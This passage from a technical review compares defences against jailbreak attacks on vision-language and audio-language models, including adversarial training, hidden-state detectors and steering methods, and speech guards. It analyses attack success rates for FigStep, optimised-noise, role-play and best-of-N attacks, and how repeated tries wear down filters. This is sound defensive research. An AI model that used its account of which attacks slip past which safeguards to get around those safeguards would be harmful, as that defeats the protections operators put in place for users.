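A more direct approach is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. Malik and colleagues write the objective for a whole vision-language model as

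min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

Here x is a picture, p the prompt, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. The loss L is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. The noise δ can change each colour value by at most ε. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps.

Training alternates between the two parts of the formula. The inner part simulates an attack by searching for the noise that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to make the correct answer likely despite that noise. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeMLLM, a defence that uses the same kind of alternation.

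Hardening only the image encoder takes less compute. FARE and Sim-CLIP retrain CLIP's image encoder on images with optimised noise, but keep its vectors close to the original ones so that it still works with existing models. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA to use AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder adversarially trained on a huge collection of web images and captions.

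The table shows their results on clean pictures and under their strongest attack at ε = 8/255. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions, averaged over two datasets. Question scores are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four datasets. "Full" means the researchers also adversarially trained the language model and the network that connects it to the encoder.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
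|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Standard CLIP, full | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6 | under 1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, full | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With standard CLIP, full adversarial training nearly halved the clean caption score and gave no protection. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it improved both scores under attack and made results on clean pictures slightly worse, though most of the gain still came from the encoder. Malik and colleagues conclude that full adversarial training helps only if the encoder is already robust, and they mention a parallel study in which it also failed on standard CLIP.

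The likely reason is that a fragile encoder gives the language model vectors that no longer identify the picture. Training can't teach the language model to recover information the encoder has lost, and may teach it to rely less on pictures in general. Updating the robust encoder during this training also lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

Hardened encoders do worse than standard CLIP on some tasks, and average scores partly hide this. On questions that require reading text in a picture, the clean score was 42.9% with standard CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. Resistance to optimised noise also does not seem to guarantee resistance to bad weather. When fog in the pictures went from light to heavy, caption scores dropped by 14% with standard CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE.

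### E2AT and the conflicting evidence

E2AT, a defence from 2025, seems to contradict the finding about encoders. It adversarially trains the connecting network and language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses a standard CLIP encoder, and the E2AT paper reports strong protection.

The training combines two kinds of attack on 520 harmful questions, one that adds noise to an image and one that adds an optimised string of characters to the text. The model learns to refuse these inputs and to answer ordinary ones as before. The training adjusts the weight of these two goals according to recent losses, and a reference model helps keep the model's behaviour stable.

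The developers first tested E2AT against three text attacks and two attacks with meaningful pictures. The table shows some of the attack success rates on LLaVA, in per cent.

| Defence | Logic (text) | Persuasion (text) | Template (text) | FigStep | Query-relevant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 25 | 69 | 36 | 32 |
| Hardened image encoder | 68 | 28 | 64 | 34 | 25 |
| VLGuard | 5 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
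| E2AT | 0 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 0 |

None of these attacks uses optimised noise in the image, so the table can't show whether E2AT stops such noise. E2AT's advantage over VLGuard comes almost entirely from the template attack, which is typed text, and VLGuard did better on FigStep.

The evidence on noise comes from a separate test of E2AT that its developers call adaptive. They assumed that the attacker knows the defence, and ran three attacks of 100 attempts each. The success rate of BAP, which optimises both picture and text, fell from 68% to 2%. The rates for two text attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, fell from 98% and 100% to 8% each. These reductions are large, but all three attacks are existing methods that were not designed to exploit E2AT's particular weaknesses.

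E2AT raised LLaVA's accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary picture questions, from 54.5% to 57.7%. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.7% on Bunny and from 65.0% to 61.5% on mPLUG-Owl2, the other two models tested. When the developers trained LLaVA to refuse with one fixed sentence instead of varied answers, its accuracy was only 50.5%, and it also gave that sentence in reply to legitimate questions. It remains unclear how E2AT affects users whose requests are harmless but look suspicious.

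The figures for individual attacks also warrant caution. Several of the developers' tables include a LLaVA model with 57.7% accuracy, apparently trained the same way each time, but FigStep's success rate against it is 18% in one table, 7% in another and 4% in a third.

E2AT and the study by Malik and colleagues may both be right, because they train models for different tasks. A model has to identify what an attacked picture shows to caption it correctly, but it can ignore the picture when refusing a harmful question typed beside it. A language model could therefore learn to refuse such questions even with a fragile encoder. If this explanation is correct, E2AT's protection should weaken when the harmful content is in the noise itself.

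### Why noise size matters

The limit ε is part of the training objective, so adversarial training doesn't expose a model to larger changes. Researchers took small limits from work on image classifiers, where an attacker often wants to hide the noise from people. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot usually supplies the image themselves, so they don't need to hide the noise from anyone.

Malik and colleagues tested jailbreaks with noise limits far above the 4/255 used to harden the encoders. They paired noisy images with about 1,200 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and counted the answers that an automatic classifier labelled toxic.

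| Encoder | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, full | 196 | 252 | 261 |

FARE halved the number of toxic answers at the smallest noise limit, but at the largest, the model with FARE gave more toxic answers than the undefended model. A tester who used only the 16/255 limit would have ranked FARE close to AdvXLCLIP-L and missed this failure.

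The counts measure vulnerability only roughly. Any noise allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so a perfect search would do at least as well at the higher limit. But standard CLIP's count fell from 573 to 503, so the search did not find the strongest noise. The prompts can also produce toxic text without any attack, and the table has no column for clean pictures. Some of the remaining 196 to 261 toxic answers may therefore not be caused by the noise.

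### Words and objects survive denoising

Typographic and dispersed attacks survive denoising, just as large print survives a slight blur. A better denoiser doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues preferred a diffusion denoiser to an older smoothing filter partly because it preserved more detail and gave better scores on ordinary tasks.

Adversarial training of an encoder has a similar limitation. It teaches the encoder to treat a noisy picture like the clean original, but the clean original of a FigStep picture already contains the harmful request. In the E2AT developers' tests, this training reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA only from 36% to 34%. On mPLUG-Owl2 the rate fell from 32% to 4%, but the model may have become worse at reading text in images, since its accuracy on ordinary questions also dropped, from 65.0% to 58.4%.

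CIDER faces the same difficulty, and had almost no effect on FigStep and MML on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave no signal on the picture attacks in their eleven-attack suite, although those scores predate a correction to their code. They describe this as a mismatch between the defence and the threat rather than a defect.

Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for optimised noise and list its uncertain effect on other attacks as a limitation, so its failure on written words does not refute their claim about noise. JailGuard's weak results are harder to excuse, because Zhang and Zhang present it as a universal framework for detecting attacks, and it also barely reduced the success of FigStep and MML attacks on GPT-4o. An operator would need to pair a noise defence with one that handles meaning.

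### Do noise attacks reach closed models?

An attacker without access to a closed model's internals must either compute the noise on an open model or work from the closed model's answers alone.

Malik and colleagues found that how well noise transfers between open models depends mainly on the image encoder, and that sharing a language model makes little difference. They built several versions of LLaVA with the same language model and different encoders. At ε = 8/255, noise computed on the version with the standard CLIP encoder cut that version's caption score on one dataset from 126.5 to 2.0. The version with the FARE encoder scored 114.1 on the same attacked images, compared with 117.9 on clean ones. Noise computed on the FARE version transferred better, cutting the standard version's score to 44.9, perhaps because FARE is derived from CLIP. These attacks spoiled captions, and noise meant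 to produce harmful answers might transfer differently.

There is little evidence on closed models. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V resisted their noisy pictures without a defence. The noise may have failed to transfer, or GPT-4V may have refused because of the harmful question typed beside the picture. A test with harmless typed text would help separate these explanations. GPT-4V also dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

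Until stronger evidence appears, written and dispersed requests are the more pressing concern for closed services, because an attacker can use them without knowing anything about the encoder. Noise is a much more serious threat to models with public weights, because an attacker can optimise it on the target model itself and use as much of it as needed. Noise is possibly also a much more serious threat to closed products built on a public encoder.

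## Detecting and steering attacks through a vision-language model's hidden states

Instead of pairing a noise defence with one that handles meaning, several teams have looked for attacks in the language model's hidden states, its internal vectors. Typed text, photographs and pictures of text all become the same kind of vector inside the model, so the teams hoped that one defence could cover every class of attack.

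### Directions that track refusal or harm

A language model computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token at each of its layers. Researchers mostly study the last input token's vector, because the model uses it to generate the first word of its answer. They average this vector separately over requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction that tracks refusal. Comparing harmful with harmless requests in the same way gives a direction that tracks harm.

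A detector measures how closely a new input's vector aligns with such a direction. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction from the vector, and the model continues from the changed vector. Researchers have also tried both methods on audio-language models.

In an invented example where vectors have two numbers, the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To get a vector's projection on r, we multiply their matching numbers and add the products. The model refuses when the projection is above 4.

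| Input | Vector | Projection on r | Cosine similarity to r | Projection after adding 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed question | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 | 6.8 |
| Attack with a picture | (5, 0) | 3.0 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| Harmless question | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A detector that blocks inputs with a similarity above 0.5 catches the attack, which the model would have answered. Adding 2r makes the model refuse the attack and still answer the harmless question. Adding 5r would make it refuse the harmless question too, and subtracting 2r would make it answer the harmful typed question.

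### HiddenDetect, ASTRA and CoCA

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built their refusal vector from words. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, as the model itself does at its last layer. Their vector r has a 1 for each of about twenty words that go with refusals and a 0 for all others. For layer l, with word scores hₗ, the similarity is

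Fₗ = cos(hₗ, r)

HiddenDetect adds up the similarities over a range of layers and flags the input if the total is above a threshold. The researchers chose the range using six harmful and six harmless example prompts. It runs from the first to the last layer at which the two groups differed more than they did at the model's final layer.

The study reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, HiddenDetect scored 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on typographic FigStep pictures. In a separate comparison on FigStep pictures, the score depended heavily on the choice of layers. It was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 without the chosen ones.

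ASTRA steers instead of detecting. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, derived its direction from pictures with optimised noise:

1. They made 16 such pictures and masked random parts of each, to find the parts that did most to make the model comply.
2. They subtracted the hidden state with those parts masked from the hidden state with them present. The average over the 16 pictures is the attack direction v.
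3. While the model writes its answer, ASTRA subtracts some of v from the hidden state h of each new token.

The amount depends on how far h already points along v:

h′ = h − α · max(‖h‖ · cos(h − h₀, v), 0) · v/‖v‖

Here α sets the steering strength and h₀ is the average hidden state over many inputs. If h − h₀ has no component along v, the maximum is zero and the hidden state doesn't change, which should protect ordinary requests. Subtracting h₀ is necessary because hidden states tend to cluster far from zero, so their angles to v are all similar. At the smallest noise limit, noise attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 50% with steering that didn't subtract h₀, and 6% with steering that did.

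ASTRA hardly affected MM-Vet scores and added almost no time, but its protection varied across attacks. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, without and then with ASTRA, when the steering direction came only from pictures with the smallest noise.

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise, new pictures | 70.9 → 5.5 | 69.1 → 1.8 | 74.6 → 21.8 |
| Printed words | 43.8 → 11.3 | 22.5 → 6.3 | 38.8 → 33.8 |
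| Generated scene and printed words | 43.3 → 8.8 | 55.0 → 25.0 | 61.3 → 40.0 |
| Optimised text, no picture attack | 58.2 → 9.1 | 92.7 → 14.6 | 81.8 → 30.9 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the direction may capture a harmful feature common to different kinds of attack. The results for MiniGPT-4 fit this well. But on Qwen2-VL, the newest of the three models, ASTRA stopped about 70% of otherwise successful noise attacks and only 13% of those using printed words. A direction derived from text jailbreaks also had no effect on noise attacks against that model. These results suggest that Qwen2-VL has no single direction of this kind, or at least that noisy pictures don't reveal it.

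*CoCA* (2024) changes the scores that the model gives to each possible next word, rather than its hidden states. It computes the scores with and without a safety prompt, multiplies the difference by a number α and adds the result to the scores. Suppose "Sorry" scores 1 without the prompt and 2 with it, while "Sure" scores 3 without it and 2.5 with it. With α = 2, CoCA raises "Sorry" by 2 and lowers "Sure" by 1, which puts "Sorry" ahead. If a request has nothing to do with safety, the prompt should barely change the scores, so CoCA should have little effect.

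CoCA can only amplify an effect that the prompt already has. If the model fails to detect the harm even when prompted to look for it, the difference between its outputs with and without the prompt is close to zero. If the prompt makes the model respond more cautiously to a harmless request, CoCA amplifies that effect too.

### Two accounts of why images weaken refusal

ASTRA and CoCA are both based on the assumption that the model still carries some sign of the attack. The opposite view comes from two papers, including *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, in which Guo and colleagues found widespread over-refusal. On this view, a picture disturbs the model so much that it no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, that the model does separate them but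 that the signal fails to lead to refusal.

Which defences should work depends on which account is right. If the model's hidden states no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a detector that reads them cannot catch the attack, so the defence must use a separate guard model or a caption that expresses the harmful content in words. If the hidden states still carry the distinction, a detector should catch even the attacks that succeed, and steering the hidden states towards refusal should stop those attacks without affecting harmless requests.

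Wei and colleagues took harmful requests with pictures and separated those that a model refused from those that it answered. Their jailbreak direction d, of length 1, points from the average hidden state of the refused requests to that of the answered ones. For a new input they run the model with and without the picture and measure how far the picture moves the hidden state along d:

s = (h_with picture − h_without picture) · d

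The JRS-Rem defence subtracts s·d from the hidden state if s is more than a fifth of the length of the whole movement, and leaves the rest of the picture's contribution unchanged.

The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. Each picture combines a generated scene with printed words. "Open" means that the typed text also states the harmful request, and "hidden" means that only the picture does. HADES is a collection of harmful requests with matching pictures. ShiftDC, a defence based on the first account, corrects the picture's effect along a direction that separates harmful from harmless text. The researchers left out ECSO's initial check for harm, so ECSO answered every request from a caption.

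| Defence | HADES, open | HADES, hidden | MM-SafetyBench, open | MM-SafetyBench, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 67.0 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 45.8 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 44.1 | 23.1 | 26.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 60.4 | 45.7 | 38.3 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 35.3 | 11.7 | 19.1 |

Removing an equal amount along a random direction left the open HADES rate at 84.2%. When the researchers added the jailbreak direction to requests the model had refused, it answered 68% to 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. These results are strong evidence that the jailbreak direction controls whether LLaVA refuses.

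Steering LLaVA towards refusal is weaker evidence that the model recognises the harm, because a strong enough push makes it refuse any request. Wei and colleagues base their case for recognition on two other findings. The first is that a simple classifier could tell harmless, refused and answered requests apart almost perfectly from their hidden states. But the harmless requests came from LLaVA's own training data and the harmful ones from attack collections, so the classifier may partly have learned differences in topic or picture style. The second is that the model's harmful answers often contained safety warnings, but the phrases counted as warnings include "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in any helpful answer.

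The accounts may also describe different attacks. In the open condition, the harm is in the typed text, where safety training is strongest. The first account is based on hidden requests, and JRS-Rem was much weaker on those in HADES. On LLaVA, it removed about half of the successful attacks, compared with 85% for open requests. It worked about as well on hidden requests as on open ones on two other models, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, so LLaVA may be worse at understanding the pictures. If attacks succeeded because the model no longer recognised harm, ECSO's captions should help most when the harm is only in the picture. They helped less on HADES, but this doesn't settle the matter because the captions may have left out the harm.

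### Following an input through the layers

A better test of recognition would use harmless requests that look harmful. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test for a detector called MTK. The detector is based on their idea that an attack resembles harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others, so checking a single layer or direction can miss it.

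MTK stores the hidden states of 300 harmless and 300 harmful requests that include pictures. At each layer, it ranks all 600 from nearest to farthest from a new input and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is close to the top of the ranking if the input is among harmless requests. The averages from all the layers form the input's trajectory. An Isolation Forest trained on harmless trajectories then flags the input if random cuts easily separate its trajectory from the harmless ones.

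The MTK paper also retests HiddenDetect and JailGuard on the two models Jiang and colleagues used, with harmless questions from the same source, MM-Vet. The table shows the AUROC reported in the HiddenDetect paper and in the MTK paper.

| Detector and model | MM-SafetyBench, HiddenDetect paper | MM-SafetyBench, MTK paper | FigStep, HiddenDetect paper | FigStep, MTK paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 | 0.997 | 0.968 | 0.846 | 0.877 |
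| HiddenDetect, Qwen-VL | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.980 |
| JailGuard, LLaVA-1.6 | 0.859 | 0.533 | 0.715 | 0.522 |
| JailGuard, Qwen-VL | 0.772 | 0.750 | 0.655 | 0.855 |
| MTK, LLaVA-1.6 | – | 0.911 | – | 0.959 |
| MTK, Qwen-VL | – | 0.818 | – | 0.992 |

The two papers disagree about which attack HiddenDetect detects better on Qwen-VL. They also disagree about JailGuard on LLaVA, which is a fairly good detector in one paper's results and little better than guessing in the other's. These differences between two runs of nominally the same test are larger than most of the gaps between rival defences, and neither paper gives enough detail to explain them.

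HiddenDetect wrongly flagged 23.4% of harmless but sensitive-looking inputs from a collection called USB on LLaVA, and 11.5% on Qwen-VL. Its word list may be partly responsible, since it includes words such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", which indicate a topic more than a refusal. A signal that survives in the hidden states may therefore show that the model has detected a sensitive subject, but not that it can distinguish harmful requests about that subject from harmless ones.

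MTK flagged only 1.4% and 7.3% of these inputs, which suggests that the finer distinction is present in LLaVA, at least. However, 50 of MTK's stored harmless requests also came from USB, and the other image detectors had no such examples. In a parallel test on text, Zhang and colleagues gave the rival detectors similar examples, and most then raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks.

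### FlowGuard and the unevenness of its rivals

Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, presented a detector at the ICML conference in July that needs no hidden states. FlowGuard runs the model three times: with the text alone, with the picture and a neutral request to describe it, and with both. Each run yields a probability for every possible first word of the answer. Call these distributions P_text, P_image and P_both. FlowGuard computes four numbers from them:

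- KL(P_both ‖ P_text), which is large if the picture makes words likely that the text alone did not
- KL(P_both ‖ P_image), the same for the effect of the text
- 1 − JSD(P_text, P_image), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so that 1 means full agreement between text and picture
- ½[H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is positive if combining text and picture makes the model more certain.

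When the question "What is this?" accompanies a photograph of a cat, the picture resolves the uncertainty, so the last number is positive. In a dispersed attack, the text and picture may point to different continuations, and combining them can leave the model less certain. FlowGuard trains an Isolation Forest on these four numbers from 10,000 ordinary picture questions and flags inputs that look unusual.

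The table shows attack success rates (in per cent) on LLaVA-1.5-7B for requests from MM-SafetyBench. UniGuard appears here only as a fixed safety sentence added to the request.

| Attack | None | CIDER | UniGuard | Llama Guard 4 | ECSO | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples in text | 58.4 | 53.9 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 57.1 | 14.2 |
| FigStep (printed words) | 84.0 | 15.6 | 68.1 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
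| Optimised noise | 51.0 | 11.2 | 44.3 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Noise in picture and text | 96.0 | 21.8 | 82.4 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| Colour cipher (encoded) | 94.8 | 23.9 | 80.7 | 20.2 | 13.9 | 9.1 |

ECSO stops most of the picture attacks but almost none of the text attacks, and CIDER shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. Llama Guard 4 is strongest against text and words printed in images, but it lets through a fifth of the cipher attacks. Its performance also depends on the requests: FigStep got past it 22.7% of the time with harmful requests from VLSU, where text and image have to be judged together, compared with 4.1% otherwise.

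Some of these figures conflict with the tests on GPT-4o, where neither CIDER nor Llama Guard 4 made much difference to FigStep. An input guard's output doesn't depend on the model it protects, so the target model can affect the results only by determining which requests succeed. Few FigStep requests succeeded on GPT-4o, and those may have been mild ones that a guard also lets through. For CIDER, the more likely cause is how Yeon and colleagues set it up. In their tests, it lowered accuracy on VizWiz, a set of often blurred photographs taken by blind people, from 56.2% to 35.2%. It may have been reacting to unusual pictures of any kind, including pictures of text.

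FlowGuard may have a similar tendency. It also cut the success of plain harmful requests, with no attack involved, from 38.2% to 3.2%. This could be because it reacts to anything unlike the everyday questions it trained on, or because it picks up the model's own inclination to begin with a refusal. Conflict between text and picture can't easily explain the drop. Results on MOSSBench, whose harmless requests look dangerous, count against the simplest version of this criticism. Accuracy there fell only from 82.1% to 79.5%, a smaller loss than with any rival. Applying the same kind of anomaly detector to the model's raw final-layer hidden states worked much worse, leaving FigStep's success rate at 39.4% and lowering MOSSBench accuracy to 58.2%.

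### How general the results are

Detectors that learn from known attacks can fail badly on new ones. Yeon and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on FlowGuard's four numbers, using attacks on MM-SafetyBench requests. Its AUROC was 0.982 on that collection but 0.558 on VLSU, barely better than guessing, while the version trained only on harmless inputs scored 0.885. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case for GradSafe-Adapt, a detector based on the model's gradients. On LLaVA its AUROC averaged 0.73 over five attacks, but that average hides a range from 1.00 for MML to 0.06 for an attack with noise in both picture and text. The 0.06 means it nearly always rated that attack as safer than a harmless input.

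By this standard, several of the tests are less demanding than they look. Some of the six harmful examples used to choose HiddenDetect's layers have the same format as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, the two picture attacks in its test. MTK was given no jailbreaks in advance, but its stored harmful pictures came from an image generator, as did many of its test pictures, while its harmless ones came from a standard set of picture questions. JRS-Rem has better evidence: directions from two other collections gave success rates within 1.7 percentage points of the original, and a direction from one type of harm also worked on the others. Its test on MML is less informative than the name suggests, because the researchers altered the pictures but left the harmful request in the typed text, where a text guard could have blocked it.

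The use of test data to choose settings raises further doubts. Wei and colleagues chose JRS-Rem's threshold by comparing results on HADES and ScienceQA, which are also in their evaluation. This overlap probably made little difference, since lowering the threshold from 0.2 to zero changed the HADES rate only from 12.4% to 11.4%. The ASTRA paper describes h₀ as an average over queries from test data, although the strength α was tuned on separate data.

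With its default threshold, FlowGuard had an average attack success rate of 8.2% and a false alarm rate of 2.4%. With a threshold set to treat 5% of the training data as unusual, the rates were 9.5% and 5.2%. This is impossible if the scores and test inputs were the same, because a threshold that flags fewer harmless inputs can't also catch more attacks. Either the two settings differed in some other way or one of the figures is wrong.

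None of these studies tests a model released in 2026, and most of the large improvements are on models from 2023 and 2024. Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem on Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model, and it reduced the attack success rate from 2.4% to 0.9% on HADES and from 6.0% to 2.9% on MM-SafetyBench. But even without a defence, Qwen3-VL resisted these attacks better than LLaVA-1.5 did with JRS-Rem, so the test doesn't show how much the method would help against attacks that still work on newer models.

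HiddenDetect, ASTRA, JRS-Rem and MTK all need the model's hidden states, while CoCA and FlowGuard need only the scores or probabilities of possible next words. Some commercial services reveal these for the most likely words. FlowGuard used that partial information to hold the average attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini to 10.4%.

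## Text and image defences applied to spoken attacks

Several of the defences described so far, such as warning prompts and guards that screen the answer, need little change to work with sound. Two studies measured how well such defences work against spoken attacks. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, tested five of them on twelve audio-language models. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University tested the speech guard VoiceShield and a defensive prompt on ten open models, most of them newer than those in *JALMBench*.

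### Five defences on twelve models

Peng and colleagues turned 246 harmful requests into speech and built eight attacks from them. They tested the attacks on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Human annotators checked 180 of its verdicts and disagreed with three.

Two of the defences, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, filter only the text of the model's answer, not the request, because the researchers couldn't reliably transcribe recordings that an attack had altered. The other three are warning prompts: one from JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful and harmless requests, one from the developers of the FigStep attack, and AdaShield's fixed prompt.

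The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the twelve models. An attack with several versions of a request counts as successful if any version succeeds.

| Attack | Versions per request | No defence | Llama Guard | Azure | JailbreakBench prompt | FigStep prompt | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful speech | 1 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Story within a story | 1 | 21.8 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 21.6 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
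| Role-play template | 1 | 22.8 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 10.8 |
| Request split between speech and text | 1 | 45.4 | 11.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 28.4 |
| Examples of harmful answers | 3 | 42.3 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Edited recordings | 18 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
| AdvWave (rewording after each failure) | up to 30 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 75.9 |
| Persuasive rewording | 40 | 90.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 74.6 | 57.2 |
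| Randomly edited recordings | 600 | 88.9 | 72.9 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 60.2 |
| Average | | 53.7 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 34.1 |

(Readers who look up the paper will find five of these attacks under different headings in its defence table. Those headings conflict with the paper's own detailed results, which the table follows.)

AdaShield has the lowest average, 34.1%, slightly below Llama Guard's. The averages include plain harmful speech, which is not an attack. Without it, they rise to 57.8% with no defence, 40.1% with Llama Guard and 37.2% with AdaShield.

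Llama Guard almost eliminates harmful answers to plain speech but reduces the success rate of AdvWave, the strongest attack, only from 96.2% to 81.0%. For this test, Peng and colleagues used a version of AdvWave that needs no access to the model's internals, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request and a speech generator reads it aloud. They also tried the version AdvWave is best known for, which computes noise in a waveform. It succeeded 81.2% of the time on average across three of the models, but they didn't test any defence against it, so the Llama Guard result isn't evidence about optimised noise.

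In the Llama Guard column, the share of successes that the filter removes generally falls as the attack tries more versions of a request. The filter removes between 61% and 98% of successes with one version, 42% with three, 30% with 18, and between 9% and 18% for the three attacks with the most versions. The attacks differ in other ways too, but a defence can look weak against an attack that tries many versions even if it stops most of the individual tries.

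### Success after many tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is about 33%. The next table compares an undefended model, against which 2% of tries succeed, with one whose defence halves that rate.

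| Tries | Success at 2% per try | Success at 1% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The defence is equally good in every row, but a tester who allows one try would report that it halves the attack success rate, while one who allows 600 would report that it has no effect.

Real tries don't follow the formula, partly because some requests succeed much more often than others. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, a model answers each of ten 20% of the time and never answers the other ninety. A single try succeeds 2% of the time on average, but 20 tries at each request get the attacker harmful answers to only about ten of them. Putting an average p into the formula therefore overstates the success of repeated tries whenever p varies between requests.

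*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at mathematical problems and at jailbreaks. For each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all problems, that chance shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because the easy problems were solved early and the hard ones remained.

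Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, a different team from the one in Taiwan, used this to predict success after many tries from a small test. They assume that the chance per try varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that have resisted every try is then roughly

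c · N^(−α)

where c and α depend on the attack, the model and the judge. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries leaves about 40% of the resistant requests still unbroken. Because α differs between attacks, their ranking can change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random alterations of the text did worse than a specialised attack on the first try and better by the fifteenth.

Tries on the same request can also depend on one another. An attacker can alter the request before each try or collect several answers to the same altered copy, and *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models these two methods separately. In an extreme case, 2% of altered copies always work and the rest never do. An attacker who collects twenty answers to one copy then succeeds 2% of the time, compared with 33% for one answer to each of twenty copies. Biroli also disputes that α is fixed, finding in tests on text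 models that it drifts as N grows. Extrapolating from a hundred tries to ten thousand is therefore less reliable than it would be if α were fixed.

An attacker may be able to get a harmful answer by repeating a request without altering it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request from text models, and half of the requests got at least one harmful answer under the stricter of their two judges. They recommend that studies use the same number of answers for each attack they compare. Both audio studies switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so an unchanged recording should get the same answer every time. Their results for repeated tries therefore come from altering the recording, and repeated tries could succeed more often against a service that samples its answers.

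### VoiceShield and a defensive prompt

Feng and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, all in synthetic speech. Every repeated attack used exactly 20 recordings, which makes the results easier to compare. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten models.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful speech | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
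| Spoken jailbreak, request stated openly | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Request inside a role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request among harmless talk | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 manners of speaking | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 edits of the sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
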